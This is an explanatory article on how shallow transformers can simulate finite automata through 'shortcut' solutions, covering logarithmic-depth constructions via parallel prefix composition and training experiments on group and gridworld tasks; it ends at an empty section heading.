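# Shortcut solutions in transformers that simulate finite automata

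## What does it mean for a transformer to simulate an automaton by a shortcut?

A finite automaton is a mathematical model of a machine with a fixed amount of memory. It reads symbols one at a time, and after each one it follows a fixed rule to choose its next state based on the symbol and its current state. A transformer, the kind of neural network behind most current language models, takes in all the symbols at once and passes them through a stack of layers. It usually has far fewer layers than the input has symbols.

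To simulate an automaton, a network has to output the correct state after every symbol. The automaton itself goes through its states one at a time, reaching the hundredth only after the ninety-nine before it, but a transformer can often output the correct states with only six or twelve layers. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) calls the solutions that make this possible "shortcuts", proves that every finite automaton has one, and reports experiments in which ordinary training often produced them.

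Finite automata model every computation that needs only bounded memory, such as following the moves in a board game or matching brackets in code up to some depth of nesting. Whether a language model can perform these computations reliably depends on how much of a step-by-step process a shallow, parallel network can reproduce.

### Four running examples

The core of an automaton is a semiautomaton, which consists of a finite set of states $Q$, a finite set of input symbols $\Sigma$, and a transition function $\delta$ that gives the next state from the current state and the current symbol. From a starting state $q_0$, an input $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_T$ produces the states

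$$q_t = \delta(q_{t-1}, \sigma_t), \qquad t = 1, \dots, T.$$

An automaton is a semiautomaton with added outputs, such as "accept" or "reject", that depend on the state. Work on transformers mostly concerns the states rather than the outputs. A function simulates a semiautomaton at length $T$ if it returns exactly the states $q_1, \dots, q_T$ for each of the $|\Sigma|^T$ possible inputs.

Four semiautomata serve as examples throughout. Parity tracks whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. It has two states, 0 and 1, and the symbol 1 flips the state while 0 leaves it unchanged. The memory unit, or flip-flop, stores the last value written to it, and its symbols are "write a", "write b" and "do nothing". The gridworld, a standard toy environment in reinforcement learning, is a line of cells with a wall at each end. The symbol L moves one cell left, R moves one cell right, and a move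 into a wall has no effect. The last example tracks the order of five objects as a sequence of permutations rearranges them, so it has 120 states, one for each possible order.

| Semiautomaton | Start | Input | State after each symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 0 | 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 |
| Memory unit ("–" means "do nothing") | a | –, b, –, –, a, – | a, b, b, b, a, a |
| Gridworld with cells 1 to 4 | 1 | R, R, L, L, L, R | 2, 3, 2, 1, 1, 2 |
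| Five objects | ABCDE | 42315, 12534 | DBCAE, DBAEC |

The permutations in the last row come from *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (Li, Guo and Andreas, 2025). Each digit in a code gives the new place of the object in that position, so 42315 swaps the first and fourth objects and turns ABCDE into DBCAE. The code 12534 then moves the third object to the fifth place, the fourth to the third and the fifth to the fourth, which turns DBCAE into DBAEC. Applying the same two permutations to ABCDE in the opposite order gives EBDAC, so a network cannot determine the result from which permutations occurred without also using their order.

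In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) illustrate parity with a world that has one light switch, and five-object tracking with a story in which someone repeatedly swaps numbered balls and the reader must say where ball 5 ended up. They also proved that tracking a chess position is at least as hard as tracking five objects if each move is recorded only by its starting and ending squares. Their proof translates every permutation of the five objects into a fixed series of chess moves that rearranges five pieces in the same way.

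*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) compares these automata to operations on variables in computer code. Overwriting a variable with a new constant behaves like the memory unit, adding a number to a variable (and wrapping round at some maximum) behaves like parity with more states, and swapping two variables behaves like the permutations. The paper also tests four recent commercial models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, on long lists of such assignments. All four did well when the program only overwrote variables, but on additions and swaps they dropped to chance level at input lengths between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Tracking state over a long input is clearly still hard for these models, but they are general-purpose models reading a text description, so the test does not isolate the mechanism that fails.

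### One update per symbol, or all positions at once

The natural network for this job is a recurrent neural network, or RNN. It keeps a vector $h_t$ as its hidden state and updates it with the same learned function $g$ at every step:

$$h_t = g(h_{t-1}; u_t; \theta).$$

Here $u_t$ is the vector that represents the $t$-th symbol and $\theta$ is the set of weights. The equation has the same form as the one for a semiautomaton, so if $g$ can represent $\delta$, the RNN simulates the semiautomaton with one state update per symbol. Update $t$ cannot begin until update $t-1$ has finished, so a sequence of $T$ symbols takes $T$ sequential steps, even with more parallel hardware.

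A transformer has no such loop. It turns each symbol into a vector, adds a code for the symbol's position, and then changes all the vectors simultaneously in each layer. A layer does this in two moves. Self-attention comes first, and it is the only operation that carries information from one position to another. The network computes a "query" from the vector at position $t$, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector at every position $j$ up to and including $t$. (Later positions stay out of the calculation, because the state after $t$ symbols cannot depend on symbols still to come.) The inner product of query and key gives a score $s_{t,j}$, and a function called the softmax converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

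$$\alpha_{t,j} = \frac{e^{s_{t,j}}}{\sum_{i \le t} e^{s_{t,i}}}.$$

Position $t$ then receives the average of the values, using these weights. Usually several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small feedforward network, then transforms the vector at each position separately.

A transformer layer uses the same weights at every position, but different layers have different weights. An RNN instead reuses one update function for every symbol in the sequence.

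If all the attention scores are equal, position $t$ receives a plain average over everything so far. This is an extreme case of soft attention, in which the result depends on many positions. Hard attention puts weight 1 on the position with the highest score and 0 on all others. The softmax never quite reaches this, but it comes close when one score is far above the rest. Among 100 positions, for example, a score 10 higher than every other gets about 99.6% of the weight. The memory unit needs hard attention because its state at position $t$ depends only on the most recent "write" symbol. The plain average is useful for parity instead, as explained below.

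Depth is the number of computations that have to happen one after another. Each transformer layer contains a small constant number of them, so a transformer's depth is in practice its number of layers, while an RNN's depth grows in proportion to the sequence length $T$. Having a depth that doesn't grow with $T$ is the transformer's main attraction, and also the reason to doubt that it can simulate anything sequential.

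### Why it looks as if $T$ layers are necessary

A transformer with enough layers can always copy the RNN by computing $q_t$ from $q_{t-1}$ at layer $t$. Li and colleagues call this the sequential algorithm and describe it for permutations. Position $t$ carries its own permutation unchanged until layer $t$, where attention fetches the state that position $t-1$ completed one layer earlier and the network applies the permutation to it. Liu and colleagues used at most 16 layers in their main experiments, so this method would process only about the first 16 of the 100 symbols in their sequences.

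A network can simulate the gridworld without working out each state in turn, even though the effect of a stretch of input depends on the starting cell, which depends on all the earlier input. For example, on four cells, the inputs LLRR and LRLR both lead from cell 3 back to cell 3. From cell 1, LLRR hits the wall twice and ends in cell 3, while LRLR hits it once and ends in cell 2.

Parity is the simplest counterexample. Its state is the number of 1s so far, modulo 2:

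$$q_t = \Big(\sum_{j \le t} \sigma_j\Big) \bmod 2.$$

For the input 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, the running counts of 1s are 1, 1, 2, 3, 3, 4, and their remainders mod 2 are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, as in the table above. One transformer layer can compute this. Attention with equal weights gives each position the proportion of 1s so far, which together with the position number determines the count. The MLP then maps the count to 0 or 1. The network computes all positions in parallel and never uses $q_{t-1}$ to get $q_t$.

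A transformer can do this because, unlike an RNN, it has the entire input available at every layer and need not carry a summary forward. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that transformers succeed as often as they do because they can turn a problem of tracking state into one of retrieving items from the context. It is far from obvious whether this approach extends from parity to the gridworld or to five objects, where the order of the symbols matters and a count does not preserve it.

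### The definition, and what it leaves open

Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each input length $T$, in which the network $f_T$ simulates a given semiautomaton at length $T$ and has depth $D(f_T) = o(T)$. This means that the ratio $D(f_T)/T$ goes to zero as $T$ grows. Depths that are constant or grow like $\log T$ or $\sqrt{T}$ meet this condition. A depth of $T/2$, which a network would have if it processed two symbols per layer, does not, because the ratio stays at $1/2$.

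A single trained network is not strictly a shortcut, because its depth is fixed and the definition concerns how depth grows with input length. Researchers also use the word more loosely for a trained network with many fewer layers than symbols. The definition allows a different network for each length, so weights that are right at length 100 need not work at length 101. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* adopts a stricter standard, under which one model has to be correct on inputs of every length. The difference does not matter in a proof that shallow solutions exist, but it does when someone tests a trained network on sequences longer than those it learned from.

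The word "shortcut" already had another, more negative meaning in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) uses it for decision rules that do well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but fail when conditions change. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows on grass but miss them on a beach. In a small experiment, Geirhos et al. trained a network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the picture and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer indicated the answer, it fell to random guessing because it had learned location and ignored shape.

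A cow classifier that relies on a spurious correlation in its training data uses a statistical shortcut. A depth shortcut computes the result of an automaton's $T$ steps in fewer sequential steps, and it need not rely on such a correlation. On the project page for *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023) stress that a shortcut in their sense is desirable because it saves sequential computation. For example, counting the 1s and taking the remainder after dividing by 2 gives the exact parity of every input, however the 0s and 1s are distributed, so it is a depth shortcut but not a statistical one. The cow classifier's shortcut is only statistical, since recognising a cow involves no chain of $T$ steps to compress. One trained network can use both kinds of shortcut, for instance if its MLP has learned the right remainder only for the counts that were common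 in training.

### Why size has to count as well

Low depth is easy to achieve if there is no limit on a network's width, the number of units that work in parallel within a layer. Liu and colleagues therefore set aside two solutions that technically meet the definition.

A constant-depth network can take a shortcut by memorising the answer for each of the $|\Sigma|^T$ inputs of length $T$ and looking it up. For parity at length 100, there are $2^{100}$ inputs, more than $10^{30}$, and no physical network could store that many answers.

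A less obvious way around the definition of a shortcut is to process the input in chunks. If each of $\sqrt{T}$ layers carries out $\sqrt{T}$ consecutive transitions, the depth is $\sqrt{T}$, which is $o(T)$, so the network counts as a shortcut. But a layer that doesn't use the structure of the semiautomaton must distinguish every possible chunk, which takes width at least on the order of $|\Sigma|^{\sqrt{T}}$. In the five-object experiments by Liu and colleagues, the alphabet had eight permutations. At length 100, a chunk of ten symbols can take $8^{10}$ values, a little over a billion, so the layer would need width on that scale.

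To exclude such cases, *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* focuses on shortcuts whose attention and MLP widths grow at most polynomially in $T$, $|Q|$ and $|\Sigma|$. It also limits the numbers inside the network to about $\log T$ bits, since a single weight with unlimited precision can hold an unlimited amount of information. The polynomial limit is a guide to which shortcuts are interesting, not part of the formal definition. For many semiautomata, the paper also gives a construction whose depth does not grow with $T$ at all. Its width grows polynomially in $T$ but at least exponentially in $|Q|$. That is tolerable in theory for a semiautomaton with a handful of states and a very long input, but no one could build the network for a semiautomaton with 120 states.

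### From states to functions

Most of the width in the chunk scheme is wasted. A chunk of ten bits can take 1,024 values, but for parity it can only flip the state or leave it unchanged. A network that computed each chunk's effect and discarded the chunk itself would have very little to store.

To make this precise, fix a symbol $\sigma$ and let the state vary. The transition rule becomes a function $\delta(\cdot, \sigma)$ from states to states, and a sequence of symbols corresponds to the composition of their functions, one after another. For the gridworld with four cells, write each function as the list of cells to which it sends cells 1, 2, 3 and 4. Then R is (2, 3, 4, 4) and L is (1, 1, 2, 3). To compose R and then L, follow each cell through both:

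- cell 1 goes to 2 and back to 1;
- cell 2 goes to 3 and back to 2;
- cell 3 goes to 4 and back to 3;
- cell 4 stays at 4, against the wall, and then goes to 3.

So the input RL acts as the function (1, 2, 3, 3), while LR gives (2, 2, 3, 4), which shows that order matters. The two earlier inputs can also be written as functions, without specifying a starting cell. LLRR is (3, 3, 3, 4) and LRLR is (2, 2, 3, 4). These lists differ in their first two entries and agree in the last two, so whether the two inputs lead to the same cell depends on the starting cell. A function records the outcome for every starting cell, so it captures this dependence, which seemed to force a step-by-step calculation.

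The functions that input sequences can produce in this way, with composition as the operation, form the transformation monoid of the semiautomaton. A monoid is a set with an associative operation and an identity element, which here is the function that leaves every state unchanged. (If no input produces that function, the set has no identity and is called a transformation semigroup instead.) For parity, the monoid has two elements, "keep" and "flip", and flipping twice is the same as keeping. The memory unit's monoid has three elements, "keep", "set to a" and "set to b". The monoid of the four-cell gridworld, with a "do nothing" symbol added, has 18 of the 256 functions that exist on four states. The five-object semiautomaton's monoid has 120 elements. However long an input is, its effect on the state is one element of this finite set, so Merrill and colleagues treat state tracking as multiplying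 a long sequence of monoid elements together.

The examples differ in whether an input can be undone. Flips and permutations have inverses, so the monoids of parity and of the five objects are groups. A "write" erases the old value, and a move toward a wall can lead to the same cell from two different cells, so the monoids of the memory unit and the gridworld are not groups. If all the groups inside a monoid can be built up from modular counters, of which parity is the simplest, a fixed number of layers is enough for every input length.

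Shortcuts are possible because function composition is associative. To compose four functions, a network can compose the first two and the last two separately, then compose the results, without computing the automaton's state at any point. It can do the separate compositions in parallel, so a number of layers proportional to $\log T$ is enough for every semiautomaton.

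## How can a transformer simulate any finite automaton in logarithmically many layers?

Composing functions in pairs gives the effect of a whole input in about $\log_2 T$ rounds, but a simulation must output the state after every symbol, not just the last. Using a separate tree of compositions for each position would repeat most of the arithmetic. Liu and colleagues avoid this repetition with the parallel prefix sum, a standard parallel computing algorithm that Hillis and Steele described in 1986. Liu and colleagues' Theorem 1 states that for every semiautomaton, start state and length $T$, some transformer with $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$ layers outputs all the states correctly.

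### Doubling the window

In this construction each position holds a function from states to states. Before the first layer, position $t$ holds the function of its own symbol, $F^{(0)}_t = \delta(\cdot, \sigma_t)$. Layer $l$ then replaces it with

$$F^{(l)}_t = F^{(l-1)}_t \circ F^{(l-1)}_{t-2^{l-1}},$$

where $f \circ g$ means "apply $g$, then $f$". So position $t$ fetches a function from one place back in layer 1, two places back in layer 2, four places back in layer 3, and so on.

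Suppose that after layer $l-1$ every position holds the combined effect of its last $2^{l-1}$ symbols. The block covered by position $t-2^{l-1}$ then ends just before the block covered by position $t$ begins. By associativity, composing the effects of these two blocks gives the combined effect of the last $2^l$ symbols at position $t$.

Here is the whole computation for eight permutations of three objects. To keep the functions short, the state is only the place of the object that starts in place 1, so there are three states. Each function is a three-digit code, like the codes above for five objects. For example, 231 sends place 1 to 2, place 2 to 3 and place 3 to 1.

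| Position | Input | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 213 | 222 | 222 | 222 | 2 |
| 2 | 231 | 321 | 333 | 333 | 3 |
| 3 | 321 | 213 | 111 | 111 | 1 |
| 4 | 132 | 231 | 132 | 111 | 1 |
| 5 | 312 | 321 | 231 | 333 | 3 |
| 6 | 132 | 213 | 132 | 222 | 2 |
| 7 | 213 | 231 | 132 | 111 | 1 |
| 8 | 312 | 132 | 312 | 321 | 3 |

Position 8 shows the pattern most clearly:

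- In layer 1 it fetches 213 from position 7 and applies its own 312 afterwards. Place 1 goes to 2 and then to 1, place 2 goes to 1 and then to 3, and place 3 stays and then goes to 2, so the result is 132.
- In layer 2 it fetches 213 from position 6, which covers symbols 5 and 6. Applying 132 afterwards gives 312, the effect of symbols 5 to 8.
- In layer 3 it fetches 132 from position 4, which covers symbols 1 to 4. Applying 312 afterwards gives 321, the effect of all eight symbols.

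The first digit of 321 is 3, so the object that started in place 1 ends in place 3. Following the object symbol by symbol gives the same answer, with places 2, 3, 1, 1, 3, 2, 1 and finally 3.

### What the padding does

Position 3 has nothing four places before it, so Liu and colleagues put $T$ extra positions in front of the input, numbered $-(T-1)$ to 0. Each holds the function "go to $q_0$", which is 111 in the example. Composing this function with any earlier one leaves it unchanged, so the padding positions still hold 111 after every layer.

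The padding also brings the start state into the computation. Once a window reaches back past the first symbol, its function becomes constant. After layer 2, for instance, position 2 covers two padding positions and the first two symbols, and it holds 333, which means "the object is in place 3, wherever it started". When $T$ is a power of two, the last position's final window includes no padding. In the example, it contains only the eight symbols, so its function, 321, is still a permutation, and the network has to read the entry for $q_0$. The published proof reads out an arbitrary entry, which is correct at every position except this one. When $T$ is not a power of two, more padding fills the rest of the window.

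### Inside one layer

The vector at each position has $2|Q|+2$ entries. Two slots of $|Q|$ numbers can each hold one function, written as a list of its values, and the remaining two entries encode the position.

Attention brings the right two functions together. Position $t$ has the code $(\cos(\pi t/T), \sin(\pi t/T))$, a point on a circle, and the $2T$ positions, padding included, are evenly spaced around it. One attention head compares these codes directly, so each position attends to itself and copies its own function into one slot. The other head rotates every key by the angle that corresponds to $2^{l-1}$ places. Its scores are

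$$s_{t,j} = \gamma \cos\!\left(\frac{\pi\,(t - j - 2^{l-1})}{T}\right),$$

which is largest at $j = t - 2^{l-1}$, and it copies the function from there into the other slot.

Adjacent points on the circle are close together, so the best score beats the next by only about $\gamma\pi^2/(2T^2)$. The construction therefore uses a very large $\gamma$, $100\,T^2(\log|Q| + \log T)$, so that the softmax gives almost all the weight to a single position. The copied entries are then off by at most 0.1, and because they stand for whole numbers, the MLP can still distinguish them.

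The MLP now has to compute $f \circ g$ from the two lists. A lookup table over all pairs of functions would need $|Q|^{2|Q|}$ entries, or 729 for three states. Liu and colleagues use the structure of composition instead. To find $f(g(q))$, the MLP checks for each state $q'$ whether $g(q) = q'$ and lets the value $f(q')$ through only if the answer is yes:

$$(f \circ g)(q) = \sum_{q' \in Q} \max\bigl(0,\; f(q') + |Q| \cdot \mathbf{1}[g(q) = q'] - |Q|\bigr).$$

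The indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the last layer at position 8, $g$ is 132 and $f$ is 312. For $q = 1$, the three terms are $3 + 3 - 3 = 3$, $1 - 3$, and $2 - 3$. The last two are negative and count as 0, so the sum is 3, the correct new place. There is one term for each pair $(q, q')$, so $|Q|^2$ terms in all, or nine here.

### What it costs

The transformer has depth $\lceil \log_2 T \rceil$, embedding and attention widths $O(|Q|)$, and MLP width $O(|Q|^2)$. The widths don't depend on $T$, but the largest weights grow roughly in proportion to $T$ because of $\gamma$.

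The semiautomaton that tracks the order of five objects has 120 states, so the embedding has 242 entries and the MLP needs on the order of 14,400 units. Much of this size is avoidable. If the state is the place of one object, as in the example, there are only five states. If the padding also left the state unchanged instead of sending it to $q_0$, each position would end up with the places of all five objects, which is their complete order.

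The scheme also does more total work than an RNN. For 1,000 symbols, it performs ten rounds of 1,000 compositions, while the RNN makes 1,000 updates. It is faster only because parallel hardware can do all the compositions in a round at once.

### A limit on length

A network of $L$ layers built this way covers at most $2^L$ symbols, so it needs 7 layers for 100 symbols and 10 for 1,000. With 3 layers, it fails at the ninth symbol, because position 9 covers only symbols 2 to 9 and misses the first. In the example, the first permutation moves the object from place 1 to place 2, so reading the entry for place 1 is wrong. A permutation never sends two places to the same place, so the final answer must also be wrong.

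The effect of a missing symbol depends on the automaton. The memory unit's state is correct as long as its last "write" is in the window, however long the input is. With parity or permutations, a single missing symbol can make every later state wrong.

The limit comes from fetching just one other function per layer, which can at most double the window. Soft attention has no such limit, and many automata, including parity, need only a fixed number of layers. Li and colleagues also found a scheme related to doubling inside networks trained on permutations. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes Liu and colleagues' construction as essentially the same divide-and-conquer strategy as its own multilayer network, which has no attention.

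### One set of weights for every length

The rotation angles and $\gamma$ both depend on $T$, so Theorem 1 provides a different network for each length. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, object to this and to two simplifications in the proof, which uses special position codes and leaves out residual connections. In standard transformers, these connections add each layer's input to its output.

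They prove a version without these weaknesses, using a looped transformer, which applies the same block of layers repeatedly. On an input of $n$ symbols, it runs an eight-layer block $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ times and then applies nine final layers. The weights stay the same at every input length, and only the number of passes grows.

Their network merges blocks in a tree. All positions start out active, and in each pass an active position fetches the product held by the previous active position and multiplies it with its own. Every second active position then drops out. To decide which ones, the network counts the active positions up to each position and checks whether the count is even. This check takes seven of the eight layers in each pass, because the network has to do division with remainder using only attention and small feedforward layers. A marker at the end of the input collects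 the leftover blocks, which have lengths 1, 4 and 8 for an input of 13 symbols. The answer appears only at the marker, so the theorem is about accepting or rejecting a whole string. Theorem 1 of Liu and colleagues is stronger because it gives the state at every position.

If the layers need not share weights, the remainder check becomes much cheaper and $4\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 5$ layers are enough. By this formula, 32 layers handle 64 symbols and 80 layers handle 262,144. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, but by the formula each of those lengths needs one more layer.)

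Merrill and Sabharwal also trained ordinary transformers, without looping, on products of even permutations of five objects. The training set had 100 million sequences of up to 1,024 symbols, and the networks had 6 to 24 layers. For each depth they recorded the last position at which the best network was still at least 95% accurate. The depth needed for length $n$ is about $4.8 \log_2 n - 15.8$, which fits the results well ($r^2 = 0.93$).

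| Layers needed for | 100 symbols | 1,000 symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, Theorem 1 | 7 | 10 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, separate weights | 33 | 45 |
| Merrill and Sabharwal, looped | 65 | 89 |
| Fit to trained networks | 16 | 32 |

The last entry is an extrapolation, since no network in the experiment had more than 24 layers. Merrill and Sabharwal take the fitted slope of 4.8 layers per doubling as a sign that theory and practice agree, because it is close to the 4 layers per doubling in their construction. The logarithmic shape supports this, but the slope is weaker evidence about which algorithm the networks learned. The scheme of Liu and colleagues needs only one layer per doubling, and the trained networks needed far more.

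Making the network wider helped much less. With six layers, each doubling of the width extended the reliable length by only about seven symbols.

*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) addresses a different practical problem, numerical precision. Its network recognises the language of any finite automaton with one head per layer and weights of only $-1$, 0 or 1. It writes positions in binary, so its width grows with the logarithm of the maximum length, and its depth is still logarithmic. A single network handles every length up to that maximum.

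### Weighted automata, trees and grammars

The argument uses only associativity, so it also applies to machines with infinitely many states. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (Rizvi, Lizaire and colleagues, 2024) extends it to weighted automata, whose state is a vector of $n$ real numbers that each symbol multiplies by a matrix. Hidden Markov models, which assign probabilities to sequences, and ordinary finite automata are special cases. For example, in a talk on their theorem, Liu and colleagues write the two symbols of parity as the $2 \times 2$ identity matrix and the matrix that swaps two entries. A two-state weighted automaton can also keep a running count with no upper bound, which no finite automaton can do.

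The construction stores matrices where Theorem 1 stores lists of values, so the embedding grows to $2n^2 + 2$ entries. Rizvi and colleagues need $O(\log T)$ layers for an exact simulation, but they assume hard attention and replace the MLP with a layer that can multiply its inputs together. With a standard softmax and MLP, the simulation is only approximate, though the error can be made as small as desired, and the MLP width rises to $O(n^4)$. Because the stored values can be any real numbers, small errors can't be corrected by rounding to the nearest allowed value, so the proof has to control how they build up across layers.

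They also trained transformers with up to ten layers on ten weighted automata from a public competition, using sequences of length 64. The transformers reached the target error on six of the ten automata, with between two and eight layers. The theoretical construction uses six layers, so these results match it only loosely.

Tree automata are a harder case. They work upwards from the leaves of a tree, such as the parse tree of a sentence, and compute each node's state from the states of its two children. Rizvi and colleagues' construction for tree automata stores states rather than functions, and each layer moves one level up the tree. This takes $O(\log T)$ layers if the tree is balanced, but $O(T)$ if it is a long chain. The construction for weighted automata could process a chain in $O(\log T)$ layers, because a chain is a sequence, but Rizvi and colleagues leave open whether one construction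 could achieve logarithmic depth for all trees.

*Context-Free Recognition with Transformers* (2026) shows that transformers can recognize, in logarithmic depth, context-free languages, which allow unlimited nesting and are the usual formal model of syntax. Its looped transformers need $O(\log N)$ passes for an input of length $N$, plus $O(N^6)$ padding symbols as workspace, or $O(N^3)$ for grammars that give every string at most one parse. Ignoring constant factors, even the smaller bound is a million padding symbols for an input of length 100.

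## Does ordinary training find these shallow solutions?

The proofs that shallow solutions exist set every weight by hand. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the error on examples, and no general theorem guarantees that it ends at a working solution. Liu and colleagues therefore trained shallow transformers on 19 semiautomata. For each semiautomaton, at least one network output more than 99% of the states correctly on new sequences of 100 symbols.

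### The experiment

Three of the 19 tasks involve no groups: the gridworld with four cells, the gridworld with nine cells, and matching two types of brackets nested up to four deep. The other 16 are groups. Nine of these are counters, namely the counters modulo 2 to 8 and two tasks that track two or three independent parities at once. In the remaining seven, the order of the symbols matters:

- the symmetries of a triangle and of a square, called D6 and D8 after their six and eight elements;
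- the quaternion group Q8, which also has eight elements;
- the permutations of four or five objects, either all of them (S4 and S5) or only the even ones (A4 and A5).

The networks followed the design of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They had between 1 and 16 layers, vectors and MLPs of width 512, and eight attention heads per layer. Each training sequence consisted of 100 randomly chosen symbols, and the network had to output the state at every position. If $Y_{t,q_t}$ is the probability that the network gave to the correct state at position $t$, the training loss was

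$$L = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{Y_{t,q_t}}.$$

Each sequence had 100 labels, one for each prefix. Training used new random sequences at every step, between 600,000 and 5 million in total depending on the task, though the main text of the paper gives a limit of one million. Liu and colleagues measured the share of correct states over all positions of 2,048 fresh sequences. They trained 20 networks for each combination of task and depth and reported the best and median results. The whole series took about 10,000 GPU hours.

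The table gives the smallest number of layers at which the best run and the median run each reached 99%. "Solvable" means that the groups in the transformation monoid can be built up from modular counters. Liu and colleagues proved that a depth independent of the input length is enough for solvable semiautomata. For the others, no fixed depth is enough at polynomial width unless a standard conjecture in complexity theory is false.

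| Task | States | Solvable | Layers, best run | Layers, median run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 31 | yes | 1 | 2 |
| Gridworld with 9 cells | 9 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| Counter modulo 5 | 5 | yes | 2 | 3 |
| D8 | 8 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| Q8 | 8 | yes | 6 | 13 |
| A5 | 60 | no | 7 | 8 |
| A4 | 12 | yes | 10 | 15 |
| S4 | 24 | yes | 13 | not by 16 |
| S5 | 120 | no | 13 | 16 |

### What a score of 99% establishes

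A three-layer network that outputs the right D8 state at nearly all of 100 positions must have learned some parallel computation that works on new sequences. Three layers are too few to compute the states one per layer, and the network cannot have memorised the answers because test sequences almost never appear in training.

This does not make it an exact simulator. An accuracy of 99% means one wrong state per sequence on average. Even a reported 100% is rounded, so about a hundred of the 204,800 states in the test set could still be wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that no test of this kind could confirm perfect accuracy, because there are far too many possible inputs to sample thoroughly.

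They also expect some mistakes. Their construction for counters works like the one-layer solution for parity. The MLP stores the remainder for each possible count, and training doesn't teach a network the remainder for counts missing from its training data. Among 100 fair random bits, the number of 1s falls between 35 and 65 more than 99% of the time, so a test on fresh random sequences rarely includes counts outside that range. Tests with other symbol frequencies do reveal the errors.

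The scores also don't show which algorithm a network uses. Liu and colleagues found that some attention patterns in gridworld networks resemble one of the constructions in their proofs, but they did not claim that training finds those constructions. Li and colleagues later trained language models to output the state after each prefix of 100-symbol permutation sequences, and found signs of one algorithm in some models and a different one in others.

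### Best runs and typical runs

Most of the headline figures are the best of 20 training runs. Liu and colleagues report the best run because they wanted to know whether gradient descent can find a shallow solution at all, and one success is enough to show that it can. The best of 20 is a poor guide to what a single run will achieve. On S5 with 12 layers, the best network reached 97.2% and the median 91.3%. With 9 layers, the best reached 86.3% and the median 40.1%.

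The gap was also large for parity, even though parity has a one-layer solution. The best two-layer network reached 99.8%, but the median reached 99% only with 16 layers. The counters modulo 5 and 7 trained far more reliably. At four layers, their medians were 99.5% and 99.7%, against 80.9% for parity and 64.2% for the counter modulo 4. The theory doesn't predict this ordering, since the same construction handles all of these counters in one layer.

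Extra layers sometimes lowered accuracy. A network can track three independent parities by counting three times in parallel, and the best runs with 9 and 10 layers reached 100% accuracy on this task. With 16 layers, the best run reached only 80.6% and the median 48.4%. A deeper network can represent everything a shallower one can by leaving the extra layers idle, so this decline must come from training.

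Liu and colleagues plotted ten repeated runs each for parity and S5. The curves varied widely between random starting points. Some runs lost ground for a while before they recovered, and in others the accuracy decayed as training continued. Three adjustments helped to some degree:

- Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, helped on the dihedral and quaternion groups but hurt on brackets and gridworlds.
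- Averaging the weights over recent training steps helped in general.
- Waiting longer before lowering the learning rate sometimes helped.

### Does the required depth follow the theory?

Ordinary training broadly does find these shallow solutions. A cascade of memory units, in which each unit also receives the states of those before it, can simulate any semiautomaton without groups, and one or two layers were enough for these tasks. Groups in which the order of operations matters generally needed more layers than the counters.

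The results for D8 and Q8 match the theory more specifically. Liu and colleagues' constant-depth construction breaks a solvable semiautomaton down into memory units and modular counters, and each part can depend on the ones before it. Both groups have eight states, but a state of D8 splits into a rotation (a counter modulo 4) and a flip (a parity), where the flip determines the direction in which later rotations count. Q8 has no such split into smaller groups, so the construction has to embed it in a larger group first. The best run needed three layers for D8 and six for Q8.

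The permutation groups fit less well. A5 is not solvable, so for long enough inputs it should need more depth than A4 or S4. In the experiment it needed seven layers, while A4 needed ten and S4 thirteen. The comparison with A4 is especially odd. A4 is a subgroup of A5, and its two input symbols were among the three for A5, so any network that simulated A5 exactly would also simulate A4.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the labels may account for this. An A5 label identifies one of 60 states and an A4 label only one of 12, so each A5 label carries more information about what the network should compute. This is plausible, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because S5 has the most informative labels (120 states) and still needed 13 layers.

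The tasks also differ in their input symbols. A4 had two and A5 three, all cyclic shifts of three objects, while S4 and S5 each had eight permutations of mixed kinds. Three symbols give 81 possible blocks of length four and eight give 4,096, so short blocks are easier to learn in A5 than in S5. That would explain the gap between A5 and S5, but A4 has the fewest blocks and still needed more layers than A5. Perhaps both factors matter, but the experiment cannot separate them because the four groups differ in states, symbols and solvability at once.

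The table lists the depths at which training succeeded, which can be larger than the depths at which a solution exists. The doubling scheme solves all of these groups at length 100 with seven layers, and it needs little width for the 12 states of A4. Yet none of the 20 seven-layer networks exceeded 90.9% on A4.

Later experiments on A5 suggest that the choice of symbols matters a great deal. He, Fan and colleagues (*Ceiling of a Task*, 2026) used all 60 even permutations as input symbols, and their eight-layer network found the correct final product of 64 symbols 88.6% of the time. The median eight-layer network of Liu and colleagues, with three symbols, output 99.4% of the states correctly at length 100. The comparison is rough, because the second figure is an average over all positions, including the easy early ones. The trend that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to their own A5 networks implies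 16 layers for 100 symbols, more than twice the seven layers in the table.

### Constant or logarithmic depth?

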